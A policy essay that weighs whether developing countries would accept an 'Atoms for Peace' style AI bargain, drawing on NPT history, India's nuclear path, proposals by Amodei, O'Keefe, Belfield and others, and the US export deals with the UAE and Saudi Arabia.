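# Would Developing Countries Accept an "Atoms for Peace" Bargain on AI?

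## What the nuclear bargain offered and how developing countries responded

Under an "Atoms for Peace" bargain on artificial intelligence, countries that lead in AI would supply others with chips, computing power or advanced models. In return, the recipients, most of them developing countries, would accept limits on the AI they build, use or pass on to others. Several AI company leaders and researchers have proposed versions of this. The name comes from a 1953 speech in which US President Dwight Eisenhower offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Whether developing countries would agree depends on what they would receive and give up, and on whether the two sides could rely on each other once the exchange had begun.

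*Compute* is the computing power that developers need to train and run AI models, most of it from specialised chips in data centres. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, its *model weights*, and whoever holds them can run the model. Some developers let anyone download the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) points out that users of such an *open-weight model* can run and adapt it without depending on a central provider. For the same reason, a supplier cannot easily take the model back.

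### From Eisenhower's speech to the treaty

Before Eisenhower's plan, the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan in 1946, under which an international body would control all dangerous nuclear activity. The Soviet Union refused it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, cites one explanation, that Soviet leaders saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

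In *Atoms for Peace*, his speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, Eisenhower (1953) proposed that the nuclear powers give part of their uranium and other nuclear material to a new international agency. The agency would guard this stock and allocate it to medicine, agriculture and, as a special purpose, electricity for the "power-starved areas of the world". He set no conditions for the recipient countries, and he saw it as an advantage that work could start before governments had agreed on a worldwide inspection system. His stated aims mostly concerned the other great powers. He wanted to begin shrinking their stockpiles and to open a new channel for talks with the Soviet Union.

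The conditions came later. UN members unanimously approved the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in October 1956, and it began work in 1957. Milestone Documents' *Dwight D. Eisenhower* gives its two tasks as promoting peaceful nuclear power and discouraging the spread of weapons. The shared stock of nuclear material remained small. Suppliers preferred to deal with each recipient separately, on widely varying terms. The IAEA came to provide mainly technical help and *safeguards*, the inspections and accounting used to check whether technology supplied for peaceful purposes is still used peacefully.

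The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 turned these separate deals into a general exchange. The text, in *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five countries qualify: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Four articles contain the core of the bargain.

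| Article | Who makes the promise | What they promise |
|---|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons | Not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, or to seek help in making them |
| III | States without nuclear weapons | To accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities |
| III | All parties | Not to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material |
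| IV | All parties | To respect every party's right to peaceful nuclear energy, and to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information, with consideration for developing areas |
| VI | All parties | To negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament |

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. Under Article III, inspectors account for a country's uranium and plutonium. Nobody measures whether the exchange under Article IV is the fullest possible, and Article VI sets no deadline, warhead numbers or penalty. States without weapons therefore accepted a duty that others could verify in exchange for promises they had no way to verify themselves. They could still leave, because Article X allows a party to withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

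### Most joined, and many complained

*Divisions Among Nuclear States Mar NPT Meeting* (Kuramitsu, Shetty and Kimball, 2025) lists 191 parties to the NPT. That figure includes North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003 and whose status remains disputed. India, Pakistan, Israel and South Sudan are outside the treaty.

Developing countries had reasons besides civilian technology to join the treaty, so near-universal membership is weaker evidence of that technology's appeal than it looks. Most had no weapons programme to give up, so Article II's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons required little of them. They also gained from their neighbours' restraint. *A Broken Bargain?*, a 2026 analysis by the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, describes a collective-security logic among the states without nuclear weapons, which renounced them alongside an assurance that the nuclear powers would pursue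 disarmament. An AI bargain would need an equivalent, since a country that values AI mainly for growth may see little security in its neighbour's promise to train smaller models.

The complaints date back at least to 1990, when disputes over disarmament kept the fourth review conference from adopting a final declaration, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute. In 1995 the parties nevertheless extended the treaty indefinitely, and the states without nuclear weapons thereby gave up the leverage of a future vote on renewal. The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, still insists that this extension never meant nuclear-weapon states could keep their arsenals indefinitely. In its *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026), delivered at that year's review conference, the group blamed the failure to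 disarm for "compounded strain on the grand bargain". It asked for benchmarks, deadlines and standard reports on warheads and delivery vehicles, which would make compliance with Article VI checkable, somewhat as compliance with Article III already is. IPS reported that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, similarly called it "simply wrong" for nuclear-weapon states to expect others to keep their obligations regardless.

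In a second statement, on Article IV, the Non-Aligned Movement objected to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries and to *export controls* (government rules on what may be sold abroad and to whom) drawn up by a limited circle of suppliers. It also asked for predictable funding for the IAEA's technical cooperation programme and warned against making new reactor designs a further condition of access. The statement lists no refused sales, so it is better evidence of resentment than of how much trade the restrictions prevented. The underlying disagreement is over the text of Article IV, which protects peaceful use "in conformity with" Articles I and II. Suppliers have read this as allowing them to withhold the technologies closest to a bomb, such as enrichment, while the Movement claims a sovereign right to the whole fuel cycle.

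The 2026 conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, the third failure in a row. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), a major reason was a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons, which the United States insisted on and Iran refused. Russia had blocked agreement in 2022 over Ukraine, and the United States in 2015 over the Middle East. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the 2026 failure to developing countries' frustration over technology.

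The Iranian dispute does, however, bear on whether countries can rely on the bargain. The IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and the United States and Israel had attacked Iranian facilities that were under safeguards, so each side could point to a promise the other had broken. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reported that by November Iranian legislators were discussing leaving the treaty. The same month, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided over peaceful uses as well as disarmament.

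### India outside the treaty

India accepted foreign nuclear technology but refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In the mid-1950s Canada agreed to supply a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water it needed to run. The reactor, named CIRUS (Canada-India Reactor, US), started up near Bombay in 1960. India promised to use it only for peaceful purposes, but no international inspectors checked that it did. Indian scientists extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel, and on 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert.

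The government called this a "peaceful nuclear explosion", a phrase that now sounds like an evasion. The category was respectable at the time, because Article V of the NPT promised developing countries the benefits of such explosions. In a two-part study of Atoms for Peace that she co-wrote, Hatz concludes that the programme sped up the spread of nuclear weapons in some cases, and CIRUS is a clear example.

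India had declined to sign in 1968 because it considered the treaty discriminatory. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a bomb before its cut-off date keep their weapons and barred all others from acquiring them. One of the five was China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962 and tested its first bomb two years later. Only the states without weapons had to open all their nuclear activities to inspectors, and the five accepted no timetable for disarming.

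After the 1974 test, the suppliers tightened their terms. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India. Seven exporting countries began meeting in 1975 and formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published common export rules in 1978. A US law passed that year required safeguards on all of a recipient's nuclear facilities, including those it had built itself. The United States had agreed to fuel the power station it had supplied at Tarapur, north of Bombay, until 1993, but it applied the new condition to that contract too. It stopped supplying fuel in the early 1980s, and France took over. The Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same condition in 1992. India kept building its own reactors, but by the mid-2000s it was so short of uranium that many of them ran well below capacity.

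India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 1998 it tested five more devices. In 2005, President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh announced a plan to restore civilian nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian and military facilities, place the civilian ones, including 14 of its 22 power reactors, under safeguards, and continue its moratorium on testing. On 6 September 2008, the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the rule that buyers must have all their nuclear facilities under safeguards. India could now buy uranium and reactors abroad while keeping its weapons.

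India's example is less encouraging than its outcome suggests for a government deciding whether to hold out against an AI bargain. India waited 34 years, and it could do so because it had trained its own nuclear scientists and could build reactors without help. By 2005 it also had a large market to offer, and the United States wanted a partner to balance China. Pakistan, which had less to offer, sought similar treatment and did not get it. The fuel dispute at Tarapur seems to me to offer a more general lesson, which is that a supplier may change its terms during a contract, and a recipient's best protection is a second supplier or the ability to do without suppliers.

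The countries that had signed the treaty had accepted full inspection and given up weapons to obtain trade that the waiver now gave India on easier terms. In a third statement to the 2026 conference, the Non-Aligned Movement demanded, without naming India, that suppliers deal with countries outside the treaty only if they join it and accept comprehensive safeguards. The treaty is less strict, since Article III requires safeguards on the supplied material but does not require the buyer to be a party. Still, anyone offering an AI bargain should expect early signatories to ask what happens if a powerful country refuses and later gets a better deal.

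### Are chips like enriched uranium?

Proposals to apply the nuclear model to AI usually treat advanced chips as the equivalent of enriched uranium. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, while most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent and weapons designs call for around 90 per cent. Enrichment requires a large industrial plant that few countries have, so suppliers can sell reactor fuel, withhold enrichment technology and send inspectors to measure what the buyer holds.

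AI chips resemble nuclear technology in some respects. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML. Computing power is also concentrated. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 per cent. In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson argue that AI is tangible enough to govern, since all computation needs physical machines, space and energy, and US controls on chip exports already resemble those on nuclear equipment. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) want the means to halt dangerous training runs. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, they propose a global register that would track chips from factory to user.

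The critics accept that the supply chain is concentrated, but doubt that this gives suppliers lasting control. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest commentary, describes the nuclear system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. Chips are smuggled, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to catch up, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed for a given result. Gomes cites a case in which US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in under eight months. The case is good evidence that controls are porous, but it does not establish that a smuggler could equip a data centre large enough to train a frontier model.

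A more serious difficulty is that model weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied thousands of times. Hatz notes that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. Chips also emit no radiation for a detector to find. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its open-weight R1 model in January 2025, countries that could never have trained such a system could download it, and smaller models run on ordinary servers. Conditions built into a model may not last either. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. A country with a usable free model has less reason to accept limits on its own AI in exchange for a better model.

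AI Frontiers' commentators also object that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and a country can grow rich without it, whereas AI may enter almost every industry. AI's strategic value also increases gradually, while even one crude bomb transforms a country's position. Access to AI would therefore be worth more to a developing country than a reactor was, but limits on AI could affect its hospitals, banks and schools, which a ban on bombs never did.

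An AI bargain would also have to draw a line between safe and dangerous technology. Hatz and her co-author find no obvious "weapons-grade" equivalent in AI, because the same chips and often the same model serve harmless and dangerous ends. Al Ramiah and colleagues would use the amount of computation that goes into training a model, with 10^25 operations as one possible starting point. They concede that more efficient methods will make any fixed figure obsolete and that experts would have to keep revising it. The nuclear line was also less clear than the comparison implies, since CIRUS was a research reactor and its spent fuel yielded plutonium for a bomb, although inspectors could at least have measured that plutonium.

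Hatz and her co-author regard reliable verification of an advanced model's safety as very difficult at present, so a supplier cannot be sure what it has obtained in return for access. They suggest "if-then commitments", under which development continues unless a test finds a dangerous capability that the parties have named in advance, in which case agreed precautions apply. This avoids an arbitrary limit on chips but relies heavily on the tests, and Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that tests miss dangers nobody has thought to look for. The testers' independence also matters. Backovsky and Bryson attribute much of the IAEA's authority to its independence, and recall that in 2003 its director general told the Security Council, against the American position, that inspectors had found no weapons of mass destruction in Iraq. Developing countries would have reason to want testers who could contradict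 the supplier in the same way.

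## Proposals to trade AI access for commitments

A country that accepts help with AI may have to promise restraint, alignment or both. *Restraint* means limiting the AI that the country trains, uses, permits or passes on to others, such as by keeping untested frontier models off its market. An *alignment condition* requires the country to side with the supplier politically or commercially, for example by removing a rival's equipment from its networks. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required restraint but left each country free to choose its allies. The AI proposals vary widely in their mix of the two.

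### A coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies. The coalition would secure the AI supply chain, build powerful systems quickly and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips. It would use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to more and more countries "in exchange for supporting the coalition's strategy to promote democracy". Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace. He hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the benefits.

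Amodei asks recipients to align themselves with the coalition. They would not have to limit the models they train or admit inspectors. He names no penalty for a country that takes the benefits and later stops supporting the coalition, and he does not say who would judge its support, though presumably the coalition would. Elsewhere in the essay he writes that it would be "a terrible moral failure" if AI enriched the developed world and did little for the rest. That conviction is hard to reconcile with the bargain, because suppliers who believe they owe poor countries new medicines cannot easily threaten to withhold them from a country that prefers to stay neutral.

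In June 2026 Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described the coalition in more detail. Members would freely share chips and the machines that make them, deny both to adversaries, and coordinate their safety rules. Under the rules he recommends, qualified outsiders would test the most powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Governments could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Members would also have to reject AI-powered repression at home and help defend one another. The safety rules and the ban on repression are commitments to restraint, while the chip embargo and mutual defence are alignment conditions. A government might accept the safety rules but not want to join a military bloc.

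Amodei says that each state would keep full authority over its own affairs, and that the coalition would gradually admit less like-minded countries if they met its standards. This partly answers the complaint that he is proposing a club of rich democracies. He is vaguer about what a poor member would receive. His main example is a common approach to approving medicines, which could speed up testing of drugs developed with AI. "Sharing" chips might mean anything from gifts to ordinary sales, and a country that cannot afford a data centre would gain little from permission to buy one. He again states no penalty for a member that breaks the rules. Amodei is chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, so the chip restrictions he favours would hold back his Chinese competitors.

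### Chips for Peace

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *Chips for Peace*, starts from restraint. O'Keefe, who previously worked at OpenAI, proposes an agreement with three commitments:

- Members regulate frontier AI at home, under common standards aimed only at catastrophic risks.
- The countries that gain most from AI contribute to *benefit-sharing*, meaning that they give others access, computing power, training or money.
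- Members act together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, mainly through export controls on chips and cloud computing.

The second commitment compensates countries for the burdens of the other two. O'Keefe wants recipients to help write the terms from the beginning and to choose what they receive. They might prefer subsidised access to models, computing capacity reserved for running them, help adapting models to local needs, or cash. He acknowledges that some people in developing countries feel the IAEA's programmes fell short of their promises. He also expects the offer to compete with Chinese aid that has fewer conditions.

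Regulating frontier AI could demand more of a country with no frontier developer than renouncing the bomb demanded of a country with no bomb programme, though the two commitments look equally easy. O'Keefe would apply the standards to systems that companies deploy in a country as well as those they develop there. A member might therefore have to keep out a powerful open-weight model that had failed the tests, even if local firms already depended on it. The third commitment is also a form of restraint, since it limits what a country passes on. But if the main non-member were China, promising not to sell chips or computing time to non-members would feel much like taking America's side.

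A central intergovernmental organisation would issue the standards, and each member would write them into its own law. The organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and powerful members would contribute their own intelligence. A country that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier chips and software. This penalty would be much more effective against countries that receive the technology than against those that supply it. The United States, for example, would lose little from expulsion because its companies design the chips. O'Keefe also worries that governments will go easy on their leading companies and find it even harder to regulate their own AI projects.

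### Proposals for an international agency

An earlier proposal, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), is a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an international partnership of governments and companies that would buy or develop advanced AI systems and distribute them to countries the market serves badly. Its models include Gavi, which finances vaccines for poor countries, and the IAEA's reserve of nuclear fuel. Countries could earn membership by agreeing to regulate AI more strictly or to limit its military use, though Ho and colleagues call this use of access as an incentive speculative. They also doubt that access alone would help much, because poorer societies often lack the infrastructure, education and local businesses needed to use advanced AI. They consider it unclear whether the Collaborative would do more good than other development spending.

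Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, instead proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. Signatories would sell large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that comply with the safeguards of a new International AI Agency, which would shape the safeguards and help monitor compliance. A country that failed to comply would lose the right to import the chips but could regain it by complying again. The rule would not affect ordinary electronics, since Belfield and his co-authors estimate that only about one in 400,000 chips is this advanced.

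Belfield's scheme resembles the nuclear system more closely than the others because it ties a scarce import to outside checks. It also depends on that import staying scarce. Belfield assumes that progress will continue to require ever more computing power, and he concedes that big improvements in algorithms would greatly weaken the case for his scheme.

| Proposal | Main offer | What recipients promise | Who decides | If a country breaks the deal |
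|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2024 | AI's benefits | Alignment: support for the coalition's strategy | The coalition, by implication | No stated penalty |
| Amodei, 2026 | Chips, shared defence, faster spread of benefits | Restraint and alignment | Sovereign members in coordination | No stated penalty |
| O'Keefe | Access to models, computing capacity, training or cash | Restraint, including on exports to non-members | Members, through a central organisation | Possible expulsion and loss of chips and software |
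| Ho and colleagues | Access to advanced AI systems | Restraint: regulation or military limits | An international partnership | Access depends on taking part |
| Belfield | Permission to import advanced chips | Restraint: agency safeguards and chip tracking | Signatories, using the agency's findings | No advanced chips until it complies |

OpenAI suggested three US-led international groups in 2026. In May, hours before President Trump met President Xi, its vice president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said the company would support a global body that included China (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China*, 2026). In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum, and in September the company proposed a coalition. OpenAI can sell access to its own models, but it cannot promise a developing country chips that need a government export licence.

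Whether China joins matters a good deal to recipients. If it joined, they would not have to choose between the two largest suppliers, but those suppliers could agree on terms and leave them no alternative. If China stayed out, recipients could use offers from one supplier to seek better terms from the other, but the United States would have more reason to demand alignment. Belfield thinks an agency of US allies without China is more likely, given the general hostility, Chinese anger at the chip controls and Western fears of espionage. O'Keefe leaves the question open, but warns that his scheme would be seriously weakened if China built its own chip industry and remained outside.

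### Benefits that a defector cannot keep

According to O'Keefe, the hardest problem in designing such a bargain is making the benefits generous enough to attract countries without giving those that break their promises the means to build what they renounced. How well an offer does this depends on the form of access the supplier provides.

With remote access, the model stays on the supplier's computers, and users send it requests over the internet. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, point out that a provider can grant, adjust or withdraw cloud computing as needed. The same is true of a model that runs in the cloud. A country that broke its commitments would keep its trained staff and the work already done, but it would lose the model. It might still use the model's answers to train an imitation, a risk that Ho and colleagues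 mention. Remote access therefore does well on O'Keefe's test, though not perfectly. For the recipient it is the most precarious form of access, because a foreign government could interrupt service to a hospital or tax office overnight.

Chips in a local data centre are harder to take back. Belfield argues that new generations make old chips uncompetitive within years or even months, so a country cut off from new supplies could not keep up at the frontier. The argument is strong for a country that wants to train the world's best model, but a health ministry that only wants to run an existing model could use old chips for much longer.

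Belfield also describes chips with a remote off switch. A small processor on the chip would need a regularly renewed digital certificate from another party, and without it the chip would slow down or stop. Other features could reveal a chip's location by timing its replies to a signal, or limit how many chips an owner can link for a large training run. Engineers still have to develop these features, and O'Keefe cautions that nobody knows how well they would withstand a determined state. If the off switch worked, a country with chips on its own soil would be nearly as dependent as one with remote access.

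Model weights fail the test because the supplier cannot recall them, which is also why they appeal to a recipient that fears a cut-off. But weights become outdated as better models appear. A supplier could therefore hand over the weights of an older model that had passed safety tests and offer remote access to the newest one. If the supplier later withdrew that access, the recipient would still have the older model.

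The test also covers defection by recipients but not by suppliers. Dennis and colleagues warn that leading AI states could go back on their own promises, and that a recipient which had planned around the benefits might end up more vulnerable than if it had never received them. The United States did something similar to India at Tarapur. Every feature that lets a supplier punish a country for cheating also lets it punish one that has kept its commitments but voted against the supplier at the UN. Belfield's list of chip features includes a lock that prevents a large training run from starting until several parties approve it. As a possible safeguard, designers might adapt this lock so that a shutdown also needed the consent of several governments, including some recipients.

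### An illustrative calculation

Some invented numbers show how the risk of a cut-off affects a country's choice. Suppose that access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a country, and that the restraint it must accept costs 10. There is a 20 per cent chance that the supplier withdraws access. In that case the country gets none of the 100 and also loses 50, because it has to rebuild services that relied on the model. The offer is then worth

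0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 50 − 10 = 60.

A country that could get 70 from freely available models should refuse. One that could get only 40 from them should accept.

Countries with engineers and data centres can do far more with free AI models than countries without them. Dennis and colleagues note that people in more than 150 countries had downloaded Meta's Llama 2 models hundreds of millions of times, and they think AI could spread so widely that benefit-sharing becomes redundant. But someone has to pay for the computers that run a free model, and about a third of the world's population has no reliable internet access.

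In this example, a small change in the supplier's reliability can change a country's decision. If the chance of withdrawal fell from 20 to 10 per cent, the offer would be worth 75, and the first country would accept. If the supplier dropped its demand for restraint instead, the offer's value would rise only to 70, leaving that country indifferent. An alignment condition that lowered the offer's value to the second country by 25, to 35, would lead it to refuse as well.

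The calculation also assumes that a country has no fallback after a cut-off. Suppose the first country kept the staff and machines it needs to return to free models, which would still be worth 70 to it. If the supplier withdrew access, the country would have 70 minus the 50 in disruption, or 20. The offer would then be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 20 − 10 = 74, slightly more than the 70 it could get by refusing. A supplier that forbids recipients to use a competitor's models may therefore deter some countries from joining, but a country with a good fallback would have less to lose by breaking the deal.

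### A dangerous race and an unequal bargain

In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who has long campaigned on AI risk, argues that the coalition, or entente, strategy is "fundamentally flawed" and against America's own security interests. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Tegmark thinks developers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it, so the country that wins the race may lose control of what it has built. If he is right, a developing country that supports the coalition is helping to speed up a danger to itself, and a share of the benefits would be poor compensation.

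The best reply to Tegmark's objection is that a coalition with a secure lead has room to slow down that evenly matched rivals lack. Amodei now also wants mandatory tests and a power to block dangerous models, neither of which appeared in his 2024 passage on the entente. The reply depends on how good the tests are and on the leaders giving up some of their advantage when a test goes badly. The objection is weaker against O'Keefe's proposal, which makes safety regulation a condition of membership for both suppliers and recipients.

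Another objection concerns fairness. Dennis and colleagues describe how a powerful state could restrict trade in a technology that would otherwise have spread through the market, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. The recipient would have to give something up to regain access to a technology it could once have bought freely. Belfield anticipates a related complaint, that his agreement would repeat the treaty's division between countries that may hold a dangerous technology and those that may not. He expects chip buyers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia to resent that division.

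Belfield answers that chip controls already affect the whole world and both American parties support them, so the realistic alternative to his agreement is unilateral control with no agreed way out. Published conditions would at least tell a country what it must do to get chips. This is a reasonable defence of clear rules, but it takes the controls for granted, and a government that considers them illegitimate will not be grateful for a procedure to escape them. O'Keefe's suggestion that recipients help write the terms is a better answer, if they can also refuse terms they dislike.

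### An offer that needs Washington

At the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, the United States rejected new global governance structures for AI. American companies design most of the leading chips and build many of the leading models, so no large offer of Western AI can go ahead if the US government opposes it. The US position is a serious obstacle to Belfield's agreement, which needs a new agency to set and monitor safeguards, and to O'Keefe's proposal, which needs a central organisation to issue standards. The Collaborative that Ho and colleagues describe could perhaps begin with other governments' money, but it would still have to buy access from companies under American jurisdiction.

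A coalition of sovereign states, as Amodei imagines it, and separate deals between Washington and individual countries, like those through which nuclear cooperation grew, are both easier to reconcile with the American position. The drawback for a recipient is that the supplier would judge the recipient's compliance without any independent body to judge its own. A later administration could also change the policy, because no treaty would protect it. If that raised the chance of withdrawal in the example above from 20 to 40 per cent, the offer would be worth only 30, and even the country that gets 40 from free models would turn it down.

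## What the United States and China have offered in practice

No government has adopted any of these proposals, but the United States and China already trade access to AI for things they want. The broadest American attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, days before it left office. *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful AI and selling American products. The administration also hoped to gain leverage over countries that might side with either Washington or Beijing.

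### Chip quotas for most of the world

The rule sorted countries into three groups. A small set of close allies could import AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could not import them at all. The rest formed a middle group, which included most developing countries as well as Israel, Poland and Switzerland. The main terms for this group were:

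- A country could import the equivalent of 50,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, between 2025 and 2027. An agreement with the US government could double that number.
- Data-centre companies could exceed the national cap if they met strict security standards and followed extensive reporting rules.
- American cloud companies with this trusted status had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. They could place no more than 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-group country.
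- In much of the world, even trusted companies could not build the very largest data centres. Nor could anyone export the weights of models trained in such centres, except to organisations with headquarters in the allied group.

These were mainly demands for restraint. Buyers would have had to guard their chips against theft and smuggling, and the ceiling on data centres would have limited the models a country could train. Washington could still have added alignment conditions through the separate agreements, because it was free to ask for other concessions before doubling a cap.

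India and Israel complained that they were not in the favoured group. India also had a practical reason to object, because Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy expected it to reach its cap quickly. They thought 50,000 chips would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries, and few poor countries could have paid for that many. For poor countries, the ranking probably mattered more than the quota, especially as the rule included no way to move up a group. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy recommended adding one, partly to counter the impression that the United States meant to exclude the Global South permanently. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed cut-off date had caused similar resentment in India.

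President Trump's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, which was due to take effect two days later. As a result, no country ever earned extra chips by meeting the security terms. The complaints show how governments reacted to a low ranking, but not whether they would have accepted the exchange.

After the repeal, the regulations still require a licence to send certain advanced chips anywhere in the world, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). The department enforces that requirement only for some groups of countries that raise security concerns, and for companies with headquarters or parent companies in Macau or in countries under arms embargoes. A developing country outside those groups can buy chips freely today because the department has chosen not to enforce the requirement there,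 and a later administration could reverse that choice.

### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

The Trump administration preferred separate deals, starting with the Gulf. During Trump's visit in May 2025, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a capacity of 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest such deployment outside the United States. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, leads the project with American partners. The campus's first large computing cluster, Stargate UAE, would use 1 gigawatt.

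The Edge Singapore reported that US licensing restrictions had at times delayed the joint projects and that the Commerce Department deliberated for months before approving G42's purchases. The approval came on 19 November 2025 (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*). The department authorised exports of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips to G42 and to Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi government. Earlier that day Humain had said it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so the authorisation covered at most 6 per cent of its plan.

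Eighteen months after Trump's visit, most of the promised capacity did not yet exist. On 26 October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reported that the first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE, 4 per cent of the planned campus, were expected to operate during 2026. The same month, Humain announced a programme with Nvidia for about 27,000 chips and up to 84 megawatts, to start in the last quarter of the year, with large-scale deployments from mid-2027. Humain also plans a 500-megawatt data centre with Elon Musk's company xAI.

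In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls on the UAE, allowing the UAE government and approved companies to obtain advanced chips without a licence (Freifeld, 2026, *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*). The approved companies are G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American firms. The UAE had given, or was expected to give, several things in return.

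| What the UAE or its companies give | Restraint or alignment? |
|---|---|
| Export controls that keep American technology from prohibited buyers, with a US export control officer in the country | Restraint |
| A compliance system for G42's chips that meets US Commerce Department guidelines | Restraint |
| Removal of Huawei equipment from G42 and sale of its stakes in Chinese companies | Alignment |
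| Investment in the United States to match what G42 builds at home | Alignment |
| Conversion of G42 and Core42 into US companies by 6 April 2027, or a new application for chip access | Alignment |
| Help for the United States against Iran | Alignment |

G42 had agreed to cut its Chinese ties before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in April 2024. The commitment to matching investment came from its chief executive, Peng Xiao, who said in AI Spectrum India's *G42 receives U.S. approval for advanced AI chip exports* that G42 would keep building as much in the United States as at home. The Commerce Department cited the UAE's help against Iran when explaining the July rule, and The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access* treated the chips as a reward, though this help was never a formal term.

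The UAE therefore accepted some restraint, but only over who could get the chips. The published terms do not limit the size or abilities of the models it trains, and they do not require safety tests before release. The United States used the chips mainly to draw the UAE away from China and attract investment, rather than to secure commitments on dangerous AI, as O'Keefe and Belfield propose.

Few developing countries could make a similar offer. The Commerce Department values the UAE's investment in the United States at more than $1 trillion, and the UAE is also a military partner in a region where Washington needs one. A low-income country has no comparable capital and often lacks the electricity for a large data centre. It could remove Huawei equipment from its networks, but it would probably need someone else to pay for the replacement. The Gulf deals are good evidence that governments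 will accept alignment conditions when the benefits are large enough, but much weaker evidence of what a poor country would accept in return for a small benefit.

Even the UAE has no lasting guarantee. The approval for G42 and Core42 expires in April 2027 unless the department acts, and the department made the July rule without advance notice or public comment. In November 2026, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, stepped down, members of Congress renewed their push for stricter controls on chips. Hancock reports that Gulf governments were more immediately concerned about whether Washington would slow its approval of further exports.

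### An export drive and a sudden cut-off

For countries that cannot strike a deal on this scale, the main American offer is commercial. The Commerce Department runs a programme to sell American AI abroad, now called American SI Exports (SI stands for "Super Intelligence"). According to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026), the department selected 33 groups of companies in November, led by 19 companies in total. The groups offer packages that combine computing hardware, data tools, models, cybersecurity and applications. US trade officials will promote these packages to governments and other customers abroad, and *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reports that the groups also get priority in export reviews.

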